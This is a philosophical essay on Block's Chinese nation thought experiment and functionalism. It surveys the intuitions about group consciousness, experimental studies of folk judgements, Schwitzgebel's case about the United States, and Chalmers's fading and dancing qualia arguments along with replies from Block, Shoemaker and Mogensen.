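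This explains how the zombie argument could go wrong. When we imagine a zombie world, we imagine particles that behave exactly like ours. But if "charge" refers to the property that underlies the behaviour of our particles, a world with a different underlying property contains no charge, just as the lakes filled with another clear liquid contain no water. The zombie world would then be possible, but it would resemble ours physically without being a physical duplicate. A true duplicate would include the inner nature of matter, and so would include experience.

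Russellian monists cannot easily deny that the nation feels anything by pointing out that functional duplicates can be made of different things, because the citizens, their radios and your neurons are all made of electrons and quarks. If the nation lacks your headache, this must be because its particles are arranged differently, so a monist needs to know which arrangements produce one large experience.

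The main difficulty with panpsychism is that nobody knows how small experiences could combine into a larger one. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Goff (2006) finds it "perfectly unintelligible" how thousands of tiny experiences could add up to the experience of one subject. He quotes William James, who pointed out that if you packed a hundred feelings tightly together, each would remain the feeling it always was. Similarly, if every citizen of the nation had a headache, we would have no reason to think that the headaches had merged into one enormous headache. But panpsychists believe that something like this merging happens in every brain, so they can hardly rule out a conscious nation on the ground that its parts are already conscious.

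Panprotopsychists do not have to explain how subjects merge, but they rely on properties that Chalmers himself finds very hard to imagine. Barnett thinks such properties would not help, because his examples seem just as absurd whatever the parts are like.

Chalmers has expressed sympathy for both Russellian monism and organisational invariance. Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that the reasons for the two views conflict. He imagines a woman who has a headache and is looking at a red apple. Her neurons are replaced with circuits of transistors or vacuum tubes, or with people, which do the same jobs but have a very different physical structure. If her experience changes or disappears, organisational invariance is false. If it stays the same, a large change in the underlying matter has made no difference to it, and it is hard to see what the inner nature of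 matter contributes.

A monist could say that the inner nature of matter explains why there is any experience, while organisation determines which experiences there are. Sebastián replies that this revives the argument the monist was trying to escape, because we could conceive of a world with exactly our matter, inner nature included, in which people saw blue where we see red.

The monist has a better answer. The weight of a bag depends entirely on the weights of the things in it, but a bag of apples can weigh the same as a bag of nails. In the same way, different arrangements of matter might produce the same experience even if matter's inner nature is responsible for the experience in each case. To show that this is more than a possibility, the monist would have to explain why arrangements with the same organisation always produce the same experience, which would require a solution to the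 combination problem.

Sebastián's other argument concerns a world that physicists could not tell apart from ours. It contains two kinds of basic matter that behave identically, but only one of them can give rise to experience. Marta lives there. Her brain is made of the right kind, and she has a terrible headache. Surgeons build a copy of her pain circuit from the other kind of matter and install a switch between the two circuits. When they flip the switch, the headache stops, but Marta notices no change and goes on complaining. Chalmers's defence of organisational invariance relies on the claim that people are very unlikely to be so wrong about their own experience. Sebastián argues that Russellian monists can't rely on this, because for all they know our world is like Marta's. He allows that monism and invariance might both be true, but thinks a monist has no good reason to believe in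 invariance.

Monists can reply that one kind of matter is a simpler hypothesis than two kinds that no experiment could distinguish. Sebastián anticipates this sort of reply and says that we cannot set Marta's world aside when the inner nature of matter is in dispute, just as we cannot set aside the possibility that the sun will not rise tomorrow when we are arguing about whether to trust the laws of nature. By that standard, however, nobody would have good reason to believe in any law of nature, including the psychophysical laws that ordinary dualists accept.

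## Is the judgement that the nation feels nothing good evidence?

Many people reject functionalism simply because it seems to them that a billion people with radios could not together have a headache. Dennett and Chalmers set that intuition aside. Block relied on it, but he did not think it was enough by itself. People before Copernicus felt sure that the earth did not move, and the feeling faded once astronomers had a good theory against it. Linguists work mostly from intuitions, but they also overrule some of them. "The horse raced past the barn fell" sounds wrong, but it is a grammatical sentence about a horse that someone raced past a barn. Block thinks that intuitions about which things have minds are especially suspect, so in *Troubles with Functionalism* he tries to show that the intuition about the nation has a rational basis.

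### Block's two defences

Block himself raises the objection that a lump of quivering grey matter looks no better suited to having experiences than a crowd of little men does, so anyone who doubts that the nation has experiences should apparently doubt that brains do as well. He answers that we know from our own case that we have brains and that we have experiences, so we know that brains can have experiences, even though nobody can explain how. This gives us overwhelming reason to ignore the doubt about brains, but we have no such knowledge about the nation.

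A possible objection to this answer is that if Block found his own skull full of trained fleas and could still tell that he had experiences, at least one flea-head would have them. Block denies that this is an objection, because supposing that he is a flea-head with experiences assumes the very thing he doubts. He compares it to trying to embarrass a religious sceptic by asking how he would feel if he discovered that he was God.

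The reply is fair, but the case shows how much Block's defence depends on who gives it. Suppose there were a species whose heads contained fleas, and who knew that they had experiences. When they first came across a brain, it would strike them as an absurd place for a feeling. They could repeat Block's reasoning step by step and end up doubting that we feel anything.

Block's other defence concerns the nation's behaviour. When the artificial body screams and winces, we might infer that it is in pain, as we do with other people. Block answers that its designers built it to scream and wince as we do, and that this explains its behaviour better than pain does. This explanation doesn't apply to us, because nobody designed us to mimic anything. He dismisses as crude behaviourism the idea that such subtle and sensitive behaviour must be enough by itself for pain.

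This removes one reason for thinking that the nation feels, but it gives no reason for thinking that the nation feels nothing, because copying a thing sometimes produces another thing of the same kind. Engineers design artificial hearts to imitate real ones, and artificial hearts pump blood. An actor who groans on stage copies only the behaviour of someone in pain, but the citizens also copy the inner state that injury causes and that causes the groan. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether copying that state is enough to produce pain, and the designers' intentions do not settle the question.

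### Neurons are an unlikely seat of experience too

Chalmers thinks we should not trust the intuition that the nation feels nothing at all, because it also seems odd that neurons could produce consciousness. He thinks arguments that rest on such intuitions end in a stand-off.

Block and Chalmers both think that brains seem unlikely to have experiences, and both know that they do. Block infers that we can ignore this kind of doubt only for brains, where we know better, whereas Chalmers infers that it is weak evidence in general.

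If the nation strikes you as mindless when you picture it, how far this should move you depends on how often conscious systems strike people the same way. Suppose that you first give the nation an even chance of feeling something, and that 95 per cent of mindless systems seem mindless to people. If only 10 per cent of conscious systems also seem mindless, the chance that the nation feels something falls from 50 per cent to about 10. If 90 per cent of them do, it falls only to about 49.

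The only conscious systems we can check have brains, and they too seem to feel nothing when we think of them as masses of cells. One failure does not prove that this impression is nearly always misleading, and Block could say that it is more reliable about crowds than about cells. But he would need an argument for that, and the fact that brains have experiences is not one. If Barnett has explained the impression correctly, no such argument is available.

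Because we know our own case, we can be sure about brains and unsure about the nation, and functionalists who want us to believe that the nation feels have to give us a reason. But Block's rule about the burden of proof tells us to reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence, and a consequence is not absurd merely because we have no grounds for believing it. The absurdity has to come from our impression that the nation feels nothing, and whether that impression is good evidence is what is in dispute.

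Block's rule also lets functionalists explain the absurdity away, for example by attributing it to the way he tells the story. Adleberg (2013) argues in *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged* that understanding something as a mechanism makes it harder for us to understand it as a mind. Block describes cards, lights, buttons and satellites at length, but hardly mentions what the artificial body would do or complain about. A brain described in terms of ions crossing membranes might seem mindless for the same reason. Even if this effect occurs, the judgement about the nation could still be true, just as a clock has no mind even if thinking about its mechanism would stop us from seeing one.

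### One little man for each neuron

Block tried to find out what causes the reaction by varying the case. His first guess was that the nation has too much mental life inside it, since its members get bored and excited. The particle pilots, who have mental lives too, led him to drop that guess and to point instead to the nation's differences from our psychology and neurophysiology. His judgements about four cases can be set side by side:

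| System | Human psychology? | Human neurophysiology? | Block's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation with one citizen per square of the machine table | Not necessarily | No | Seems to feel nothing |
| Little men who search lists and compare items as our minds do | Yes | No | Perhaps just as doubtful about its feelings |
| A billion little men, each simulating one neuron | Yes | Only on a very abstract description | The intuition falters |
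| Person made of particle people | Yes | Yes | Feels pain |

The two middle rows are hard to reconcile. Both systems share our psychology and neither contains working neurons of its own, but Block doubts that one has feelings and has no clear intuition about the other, the neuron-by-neuron system. He may have had different questions in mind, since his remark about the neuron-by-neuron system concerns whether it has a mind at all. The other obvious difference is that this system copies the brain's organisation in much more detail. If the reaction weakens as the copy improves, then we are reacting partly to the original nation's missing organisation, as a functionalist would hope.

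The original nation is still as good a case against machine-table functionalism as it was before, but only the neuron-by-neuron version could threaten Chalmers's organisational invariance. The weaker intuition about that version is also awkward for realiser-based materialists, who believe that even the neuron-by-neuron system would feel nothing. They can't rely on the intuition to support this belief, so they need a theory of what neurons contribute.

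Other philosophers are more confident in their reactions. Searle had no doubt that his water pipes, which copy a brain synapse by synapse, do not understand Chinese. This raises the questions of how widespread such reactions are and what prompts them.

### What people say about companies and robots

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published the best-known experiments on the subject. They asked people to rate ten sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences were about states such as believing and intending, for example that Acme intends to release a new product in January, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five were about experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, and averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

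A later study tested whether the word "feeling" made a difference. People accepted that Acme "regrets its recent decision" (6.1) but not that it "is feeling regret" (2.8). They accepted that it was upset about a court's ruling (5.3) but not that it was "feeling upset" (1.9). Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they deny it to groups because of what groups are made of. The reason did not seem to be that groups lack a humanlike body, since participants mostly agreed that a chair endowed with a mind by a sorceress could feel happy or sad (5.6), while Acme scored 1.8 on the same question.

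Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, object that a company differs from a person in its behaviour and organisation as well as in its make-up. Perhaps it sounds odd to say that Acme feels joy because Acme cannot smile or laugh. They repeated the ten-sentence study with 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh and got a similar pattern, with 6.5 for intending to release a product and 1.6 for excruciating pain. Another 22 people, given a list of actions, found it natural to say that Acme was suing a competitor (6.2) and weird to say that it was eating a burrito with hot sauce (1.2). The gap between the two kinds of action was about as large as that between the two kinds of mental state, although eating a burrito is behaviour. On this view, the enchanted chair does not help Knobe and Prinz, because people would imagine it acting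 like an individual.

The objection is good, and it bears directly on the Chinese nation. Block's nation has a body that winces and, by stipulation, the whole organisation of a person, while Acme has neither. So someone could reject as absurd every sentence that attributes a feeling to Acme and still accept that the nation had a headache.

Other researchers, whose work Reuter reviews in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, have questioned the effect itself. Adam Arico pointed out that Knobe and Prinz had varied both whether a sentence used the word "feeling" and whether it mentioned what the company was upset about. When he varied the two separately in 2010, the word "feeling" made no difference, but adding "about the court's ruling" made the sentences sound much more natural. He did find that people were more willing to call a man named Donald upset than to call McDonald's upset,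 mainly when the sentence did not give a reason. In 2013, Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols suggested that people who ascribe mental states to a group may be thinking of its members. Their participants tended to choose a plural pronoun for the group in sentences about mental states, and did so as much for beliefs as for feelings.

In a 2010 paper, *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared Americans with students in Hong Kong. Both groups were less willing to ascribe feelings to groups than to individuals, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong. In the abstract on PhilArchive, they describe the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a collectivity as "to some extent, culturally specific". The Hong Kong students were on English-speaking courses and answered in English, so the study is a limited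 test of how far opinions vary around the world. Even so, if the strength of the reaction depends on where people grew up, someone who uses it as evidence needs a reason to think that one upbringing makes people better judges of which things feel.

Huebner's own experiments, also from 2010, come closer to the question of functional duplicates because they concern individuals who act alike but differ inside. Each participant read about a human or a robot that had either a human brain or a computer processor, and rated on a five-point scale whether this character believed that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether he felt pain. The ratings for belief did not differ significantly among the four characters, but the human with a human brain scored higher for pain than any of the others.

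However, participants did not agree that the other three felt nothing. Of the 25 people who judged the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 chose neither. Of the 23 who judged the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 chose neither. In a second experiment, about emotion, the ordinary human scored significantly higher than the two characters with processors, but not significantly higher than the robot with a human brain. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed modest differences. It suggests that people, like Block, connect feeling with biology more closely than they connect belief with it, but that they are much less sure about an artificial person than Block was about the nation.

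Another result is a problem for materialists who appeal to common sense. Reuter reports that Justin Sytsma and Snater (2021) asked people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and made an exact physical duplicate, brain included. Participants gave the statement that the duplicate would feel pain when injured an average rating of 4.25 out of 7, barely above the midpoint, though every materialist has to accept it. They may have doubted that the copying would work, since nobody asked them whether the duplicate would have ordinary physical features. But if popular doubt counts against functional duplicates, it seems that it should count against physical ones too.

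Surveys like these can undermine an argument that uses a reaction as evidence, by showing that the reaction is less common than philosophers assumed or that it depends on wording or culture. They cannot show whether the nation feels anything. Block could also say that how natural a sentence sounds is a poor measure of what people would conclude after thinking his example through. He would be right, though people who have thought it through, such as Dennett and Searle, reach opposite conclusions.

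### The United States as a test case

Schwitzgebel puts pressure on the reaction by asking about a nation that already exists. His *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) starts from opinions that most materialists hold:

1. Rabbits are conscious, because their bodies and brains are much like ours.
2. Aliens who had evolved naturally and behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their insides were very different. To deny this would be chauvinism.
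3. The parts of such an alien could be physically separate, so a group spread out in space could be conscious.
4. Since rabbits are conscious, such a group would not have to be very clever.
5. The United States is a group of this sort.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two imaginary species. The supersquids of Sirius have nervous systems spread through limbs that can detach and swim away, staying in touch by light signals. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, but their heads contain millions of insects whose interactions control what the animal does. He thinks that if we met such creatures and could talk with them, the way they were built would give us no good reason to deny that they have experiences.

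The United States has much of what materialists usually look for in a conscious being. Its citizens exchange enormous amounts of information. The country as a whole guards its borders, takes in what it needs, reacts to attacks and natural disasters, and keeps records of its own condition. Block's remark about mimicry does not apply, because nobody designed the United States to behave like a person. If the supersquids are conscious, lacking a single compact body does not rule out consciousness. Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional on materialism, so readers who find a conscious United States incredible can take the argument as a reason to doubt materialism.

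A materialist might try to block the argument with a rule like Putnam's against conscious beings made of conscious parts. Schwitzgebel objects that a tiny conscious creature might take over the work of part of your brain without changing how the rest of your brain behaved. A simple rule of this kind implies that you would then stop having experiences, though you would go on talking about them as before.

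The French philosopher François Kammerer replied in the same year with a narrower ban. On his principle, roughly, a group is not conscious if it has its apparently mental organisation only because its conscious members have thoughts about the group and its organisation. The principle would not rule out consciousness in a brain where a conscious creature did a neuron's job without any idea of what the brain was doing. The Chinese nation would plausibly lack experience, since its officials set out to realise a mind and its citizens are following their plan. Kammerer thinks that the ban also covers the United States, and much of what the country does depends on voters, soldiers and officials who think of themselves as acting for it.

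In his 2016 answer, Schwitzgebel doubted that the principle excludes the United States. Much of the country's activity comes from people who are not thinking about the country. Truck drivers, shoppers and engineers mostly have their own jobs and families in mind, and the larger pattern results from what they do, as a brain's activity results from what its neurons do. The principle also has trouble with one of Block's examples. Suppose that the particle pilots in your body know your functional organisation and fly their ships in order to reproduce it. On Kammerer's principle you would apparently feel nothing, while a neighbour whose pilots cared only about physics would feel pain. It is odd that your pain should depend on what the pilots know about you. Block considered this change to the story and thought it made little difference.

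Functionalism implies that Block's nation has a person's experiences, because the nation is a functional duplicate of a person. The United States is not a duplicate of anyone, so functionalists can reply to Schwitzgebel that it may lack the functional organization that consciousness requires, a reply they cannot give to Block. Dennett, for example, could say that the country is not conscious if information in it does not compete for influence and become available throughout the system as it does in a brain.

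Materialists who reject functionalism cannot use this reply as it stands, because they do not think organisation is what matters. They need a physical property that rabbits and the aliens have and the United States lacks. Human neural states are not such a property, since the supersquids need not have them. Living tissue alone is not one either, since the country, like the Chinese nation, has plenty of it in its citizens. Integrated information theorists can appeal to their theory's exclusion rule, but that rule has strange results elsewhere. An identity theorist can refuse the second step and say that the aliens feel nothing, but functionalism was attractive in the first place because it avoided this kind of chauvinism.

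Schwitzgebel's aliens are imaginary too, and our confidence that they would feel pain is another intuition about an unfamiliar system. A materialist may therefore distrust that intuition and leave open whether the supersquids and the United States are conscious. But anyone who distrusts intuitions for this reason can no longer cite the apparent mindlessness of the Chinese nation against functionalism.

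## Can experience change while functional organisation stays the same?

Anyone who grants that the nation could functionally duplicate a person, but denies that it feels anything, has to accept that experience can change while functional organisation stays the same. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that the nation is conscious. He argues from what would happen to one person, so his argument does not depend on our intuitions about a crowd with radios.

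### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Suppose experience requires neurons, so that a silicon duplicate of you would feel nothing. Chalmers calls this duplicate Robot and imagines a series of people between you and it. The first has a chip in place of one neuron. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and convert its output into the signals the neuron would have sent. The second has chips in place of two neighbouring neurons, and these can signal each other directly. The series continues until no neurons are left. Everyone in it has the same functional organisation, so they all behave the same way.

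Suppose every member of the series is at a noisy basketball game with a throbbing headache. You have vivid experiences and Robot, by assumption, has none, so somewhere along the series experience must either stop all at once or fade.

If experience stops all at once, replacing a single neuron with a chip ends everything the person was seeing, hearing and feeling. Surgeons could then turn all of that experience off and on by switching between the neuron and the chip. They could also replace the neuron bit by bit, until a few molecules made the difference. Chalmers objects that any such point would be arbitrary, and that none of the basic laws we know contains a jump like this.

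Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defended sudden disappearance in 2024 with a mathematical model, which Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, criticises. In the model, H is the vividness of experience and L goes down as chips replace neurons:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness is steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at H = 0 and where H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. The second condition has a solution only while L is at least −1/4. As L falls to −1/4, vividness declines gradually to about 0.71. Below −1/4, the only steady level is zero, so experience collapses. Mogensen replies that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys an equation of this kind. H also passes through every intermediate value as it falls to zero, so the person would briefly have faint experiences while reporting vivid ones.

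The other possibility is that experience fades. Chalmers calls someone in the middle of the series Joe. Where you see bright red uniforms, Joe sees tepid pink. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and his headache is only a mild twinge. Yet Joe raves about the brilliant colours and complains about the noise, exactly as you do. If his beliefs depend on his organisation, he is also sincere. He reasons as well as you do, but he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and cannot find this out.

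Chalmers thinks this is very implausible. Experience does fade when we fall asleep, but our abilities and judgements change with it. A few patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired. He thinks it is much more reasonable to suppose that Joe's experiences are as rich as yours, in which case Robot is conscious too.

The argument resembles the puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain of sand at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. But Chalmers does not assume that replacing one neuron can never make the difference between having and lacking experience. He allows that experience could decline by degrees, and his objection is about what people at the intermediate stages would be like.

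### From chips to citizens

The argument doesn't depend on silicon, and Chalmers also replaces the neurons with tiny people, or with normal-sized people who have radio links to the body. The series then ends with a network of people controlling a body, which is the neuron-by-neuron version of the nation. If that nation feels nothing, someone whose head is half brain and half radio receiver is in Joe's position.

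Chalmers extends the series by imagining that the citizens double up, each keeping written records for several neurons, until one person with an enormous pile of paper does all the work. This is close to Searle's Chinese Room. Chalmers concludes that even this system would have experiences, though the person handling the paper would not share them.

The nation's slowness complicates the comparison, because a citizen who needs hours to do what a neuron does in one second could not be wired into a brain running at normal speed. Chalmers would run the whole experiment on a slowed-down brain, but speed itself might affect experience. If experience did fade when a brain and all its inputs slowed down, though, the slowed person would be as badly mistaken about their own experience as Joe.

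The argument does not obviously extend to Block's original nation. Its citizens implement squares of a machine table, so no citizen can take over from a particular neuron. A defender of that nation would need a different series, leading from a brain to a billion people watching for a letter on a satellite and keeping the same organisation at every stage, and the middle stages are hard to picture.

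### A switch between two circuits

Even if Robot is conscious, its experiences might differ from yours. It might see blue where you see red, as in the old idea of an inverted spectrum. The people between you and Robot could then see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid their experiences were or how many shades they could tell apart. Chalmers has another argument against this possibility, about what he calls dancing qualia.

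Suppose that Robot sees blue where you see red, and that we compare the systems at each tenth of the way along the series. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least two neighbours must have noticeably different experiences, although no more than a tenth of their brains differs. Suppose you are one of them and the other, Bill, sees blue. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that Bill has and you lack, and install it in your head as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit controls the rest of your brain.

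You look at an apple and see red. When the surgeons flip the switch, you become almost exactly like Bill, so you should now see blue. If they flip it back and forth, your experience should alternate between red and blue. But your organisation stays the same throughout, so you don't react or think anything is odd. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone paying full attention could miss such a change. He adds that if this were possible, it might be happening to all of us constantly, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing in ways that don't affect what the neurons do.

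The argument leaves some loopholes, which Chalmers thinks are unattractive. Two shades of red too similar for anyone to tell apart might still swap, and so might colours at the edge of vision that nobody was attending to.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a more serious objection in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the same body with the silicon cortex SiliBob. When the surgeons flip the switch, a system that sees red gives way to a system that sees blue, but it does not follow that either system experiences the difference.

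They argue that neither would. To notice a change, SiliBob has to compare what he sees with what he remembers. Remembering a colour plausibly uses some of the same machinery as seeing it, and his visual machinery is now silicon. He therefore remembers the apple as blue and notices no change. They also imagine a switch that destroys the whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new brain would be in the same physical state even if no earlier brain had existed, so its owner could hardly be aware that things used to look different.

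This is a good objection to the argument as Chalmers states it. A defender could try to avoid it by leaving memory out. Suppose the switch affects only the circuit for the left half of the visual field, and the person is looking at a plain red wall. The wall should now look blue on the left and red on the right, but the person will insist that it is all one colour. The mistake is about two experiences that occur together, so faulty memory cannot explain it. But this person, like Joe, is now wrong about his present experience rather than failing to notice a change.

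Chalmers originally thought the dancing argument was stronger than the fading argument, even against absent qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and now prefers the fading argument, which the complaint about equivocation does not apply to.

### Could Joe be so wrong?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines the replacement from the patient's point of view. As the chips go in, the patient notices his experience shrinking. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He tries to shout that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice calmly report a red object. He is right about his experience but has lost control of his behaviour.

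Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient could account for this horror. His remaining neurons are firing exactly as they would if he were enjoying the game, and Searle can hardly think that the chips are horrified. If the patient's beliefs are nevertheless completely different, they do not depend on anything going on inside his head. This reply works well against Searle because he thought that mental states depend on what the brain does.

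Joe's beliefs might differ from yours in a less dramatic way. A post on the blog Vacchablogga mentions that Chalmers thinks your judgement about a present experience can be partly made up of that experience. Joe lacks the bright red experience, so he could not have quite the same judgement as you. That makes it less clear that he shares your beliefs, which would be false in his case, but it doesn't give him new beliefs about going blind.

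Block accepts that Joe is badly mistaken but denies that he is in good working order. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), he says it is natural to describe Joe's introspection as malfunctioning, because the processes that should tell him about his experiences get them wrong. Chalmers says that Joe's processes must work as well as yours because they have the same organisation. Block objects that this begs the question by assuming that organisation alone determines whether something has gone wrong. Mogensen agrees with this objection but suspects that someone will repair Chalmers's argument, because something very strange is still going on in Joe.

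Phillips reports that Block cites patients who are paralysed on one side and sincerely deny it, as evidence that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers can reply that these patients also reason badly in other ways, while Joe does not. So they show that such large mistakes are possible, but not that they are possible in someone whose thinking is otherwise normal.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory of vision is more helpful to Block. On this theory, activity confined to the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even when the information never reaches the areas we use to report it. Healthy people would then regularly have experiences they could not describe. *Hidden Qualia* argues that we should be wary of inferring that introspection can reach every experience, because it could only ever show us the experiences it can reach. But failing to report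 an experience is a smaller fault than Joe's, because Joe attends carefully to the uniforms and still gets them wrong.

Chalmers bases his confidence on the people we know, who generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are rational and paying attention. The post on Vacchablogga compares two principles that fit this evidence equally well. On the first, no rational being in good working order is systematically wrong about its experiences. On the second, this is true only of beings made of the same materials as humans. Everyone we have observed is made of those materials, so observing more people will not show which principle is right. Replacing someone's neurons will not show it either, since the patient will say that nothing has changed whichever principle is true. The first principle is simpler, but if simplicity decides the matter, it is already a reason to prefer functionalism,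 and the case of Joe adds little.

This seems to me the main weakness of the fading argument, because the case of Joe tests our confidence in the broader principle without giving us a new reason to accept it. But if we reject the principle and allow that the wrong material can make a rational being wrong about its experiences, each of us needs a reason to think that we are made of the right material. Evolution does not provide one, because a creature with the same organisation that was wrong about its experiences would leave just as many descendants.

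### How do you know that you are in pain?

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had turned this worry into an argument for functionalism long before Chalmers wrote about Joe. *Functionalism and Qualia* (Shoemaker 1975) answers a paper by Block and Jerry Fodor suggesting that a state might play the whole role of pain without feeling like anything. Shoemaker pointed out that part of pain's role is to make you believe that you feel a certain way. A state that duplicates this role will produce the belief too, so a person with absent qualia would behave like someone in pain and, on introspection, be convinced that he was.

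Shoemaker argued that if someone could be functionally identical to you and yet feel nothing, you would have no right to be sure that you are not such a person yourself. He assumed that we can know about a feature of our mental states only if it makes a difference to what they cause. If absent qualia were possible, the feel of pain would make no such difference, so nobody could know about it. But we do know how our pains feel. Shoemaker concluded that absent qualia are logically impossible, whatever the laws of nature.

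In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) accepted that we know about our pain and that we could not know about it if it made no difference. He denied that the possibility of absent qualia implies that the feel of pain makes no difference. Even if the nation has what he calls ersatz pain, a state with the role of pain but no feeling, it does not follow that the feeling has no effects in you.

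He gives the example of a computer that works by the flow of a fluid. An electrical computer could have the same functional organisation with no fluid in it. The fluid still makes a difference to how the first computer works, because that machine would stop without it. In the same way, a mousetrap without a spring can do the job of one that depends on its spring. Shoemaker's argument would work if the feel of pain were like the colour of a computer's wires, which doesn't affect what the computer does.

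Block traces Shoemaker's mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that the feel of pain is independent of its causal role. On one reading, your own pain could lose its feel and still have all the same effects, in which case you could not know about the feel. On the other, some other state could have the same effects without the feel. A nation with ersatz pain would show only the second, which does not threaten your knowledge. The two readings are equivalent if pain is a functional state, but Shoemaker could not assume that without assuming functionalism.

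I think Block wins this exchange. You know that there is an apple on the table because the apple causes your belief, even though someone hallucinating an apple would be just as confident. Likewise, if the feel of your pain causes your belief that it hurts, you know that it hurts, and the nation's equally confident belief is false. Some of the sceptical worry remains, though, because you cannot point to anything that the nation could not also point to. Shoemaker continued to defend his position in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, a reply to Block.

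Block's analogy also makes his later account of Joe more precise. Your experience of bright red helps to cause your belief that you are seeing bright red. In Joe, chips largely cause that belief instead, whether or not he has the experience. His belief no longer responds to what it is about, like a fuel gauge that reads full because somebody has wired it to a battery. It is reasonable to call his introspection faulty in this sense, although no test of his behaviour could detect the fault.

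Shoemaker did not intend his argument to rule out an inverted spectrum, which he thought possible. Even if the argument had succeeded, it would have shown that the nation feels something, but not that its experiences are the same as yours.

### Accepting the chips and rejecting the nation

Tye appeals to history to explain why a person with chips for neurons has experiences and the nation does not. He is very sure that the nation has none, and thinks there would plainly be nothing wrong with dismantling it after an hour. Phillips doubts that this adds anything to the original intuition, and reports Block's complaint that Tye appeals to "plausibility" or a variant of the word ten times in discussing the chips.

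Chalmers's extension of the argument makes Tye's appeal to history awkward. Suppose that citizens replace a person's neurons one at a time until no neurons are left. The resulting nation has a continuous history going back to a living person, so Tye would apparently have to say that it is conscious. Now suppose that officials recruit a second nation from scratch, with the same number of citizens doing the same jobs. Tye's view implies that only the first nation has a headache.

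Someone could accept this, but there could also be nations between these two, in which some citizens replaced neurons and officials recruited the rest directly. If experience fades along this series, a nation in the middle will be like Joe. Chalmers also finds it odd that the distant past could affect present experience without leaving any trace in the present. Our histories affect our experiences, but normally by changing our brains.

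### Neither conscious nor unconscious

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to show that someone who thinks experience requires a brain need not accept either sudden disappearance or Joe's mistakes. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. Your experience of the game is identical to a single pattern of activity across your brain, and any different experience would be a different pattern of this kind.
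2. Replacing neurons with chips changes what carries the pattern and leaves the pattern itself alone. So at no point does the person have some other, duller experience.
3. It is vague how much of a pattern has to run through living neurons for it to count as brain activity. After enough replacements, there is no fact of the matter about whether the person still has your vivid experience.
4. Later still, the pattern is definitely not brain activity, and the person definitely has no experience.

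He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe sees the bright red uniforms, but he never sees tepid pink ones. There is no definite last person with experience, so experience doesn't suddenly vanish. No one in the series is definitely conscious and wrong about what their experience is like. Joe may wrongly insist that he is definitely conscious, but Robot already makes a worse mistake of that kind, and Chalmers's principle about the accuracy of introspection applies only to conscious beings.

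One of the two assumptions the argument relies on is that consciousness has vague boundaries. Chalmers finds it hard to make sense of a state that is neither definitely an experience nor definitely not one, and many people agree with him. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary would also be surprising in evolution, since animals evolved gradually from single cells. He adds that nobody who thinks experience is a kind of brain activity should grant that it has sharp boundaries, because brain activity plainly doesn't.

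His other assumption, which he calls neural holism, is that the parts of the pattern are conscious only as parts of the whole. He needs it because surgeons might start by replacing the neurons that handle vision. If each part of the brain produced its own share of experience, the person would then hear the crowd and feel the headache but see nothing, while claiming to see everything. This would be another case like Joe's. With holism, experience depends on whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, so vision cannot disappear by itself. This does not imply that people who go blind after brain damage still have visual experiences, because their pattern has changed and no longer includes the visual information that the chips supply in Joe's case.

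Holism is controversial, but it is awkward for Chalmers to reject, since he has accepted a qualified version of it. Lamme's theory is one of the better reasons to reject holism, because it implies that a small region at the back of the brain can produce an experience on its own. But the theory also suggests that we can have experiences we cannot report, which undermines Chalmers's claim about introspection. Block is sympathetic to theories like Lamme's, so he cannot easily use Mogensen's reply, but he also has less need of it.

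Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On that view, there is a particular neuron whose replacement by a chip makes vivid experience vanish. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than it sounds. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left. Whatever carries an experience might likewise decay while its content stays vivid to the end. The comparison is imperfect because marks on paper stop being a sentence when nobody can read them, whereas no reader determines when brain activity stops being an experience.

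Mogensen's reply works better for materialists than for dualists. If an experience is identical to a pattern of brain activity, any vagueness in the pattern is also vagueness in the experience, and nothing more needs explaining. A dualist who ties experience to neurons thinks a basic law connects two distinct things, and would have to say either that the law is vague or that it sets a threshold at some exact number of neurons. We don't expect a basic law of nature to do either.

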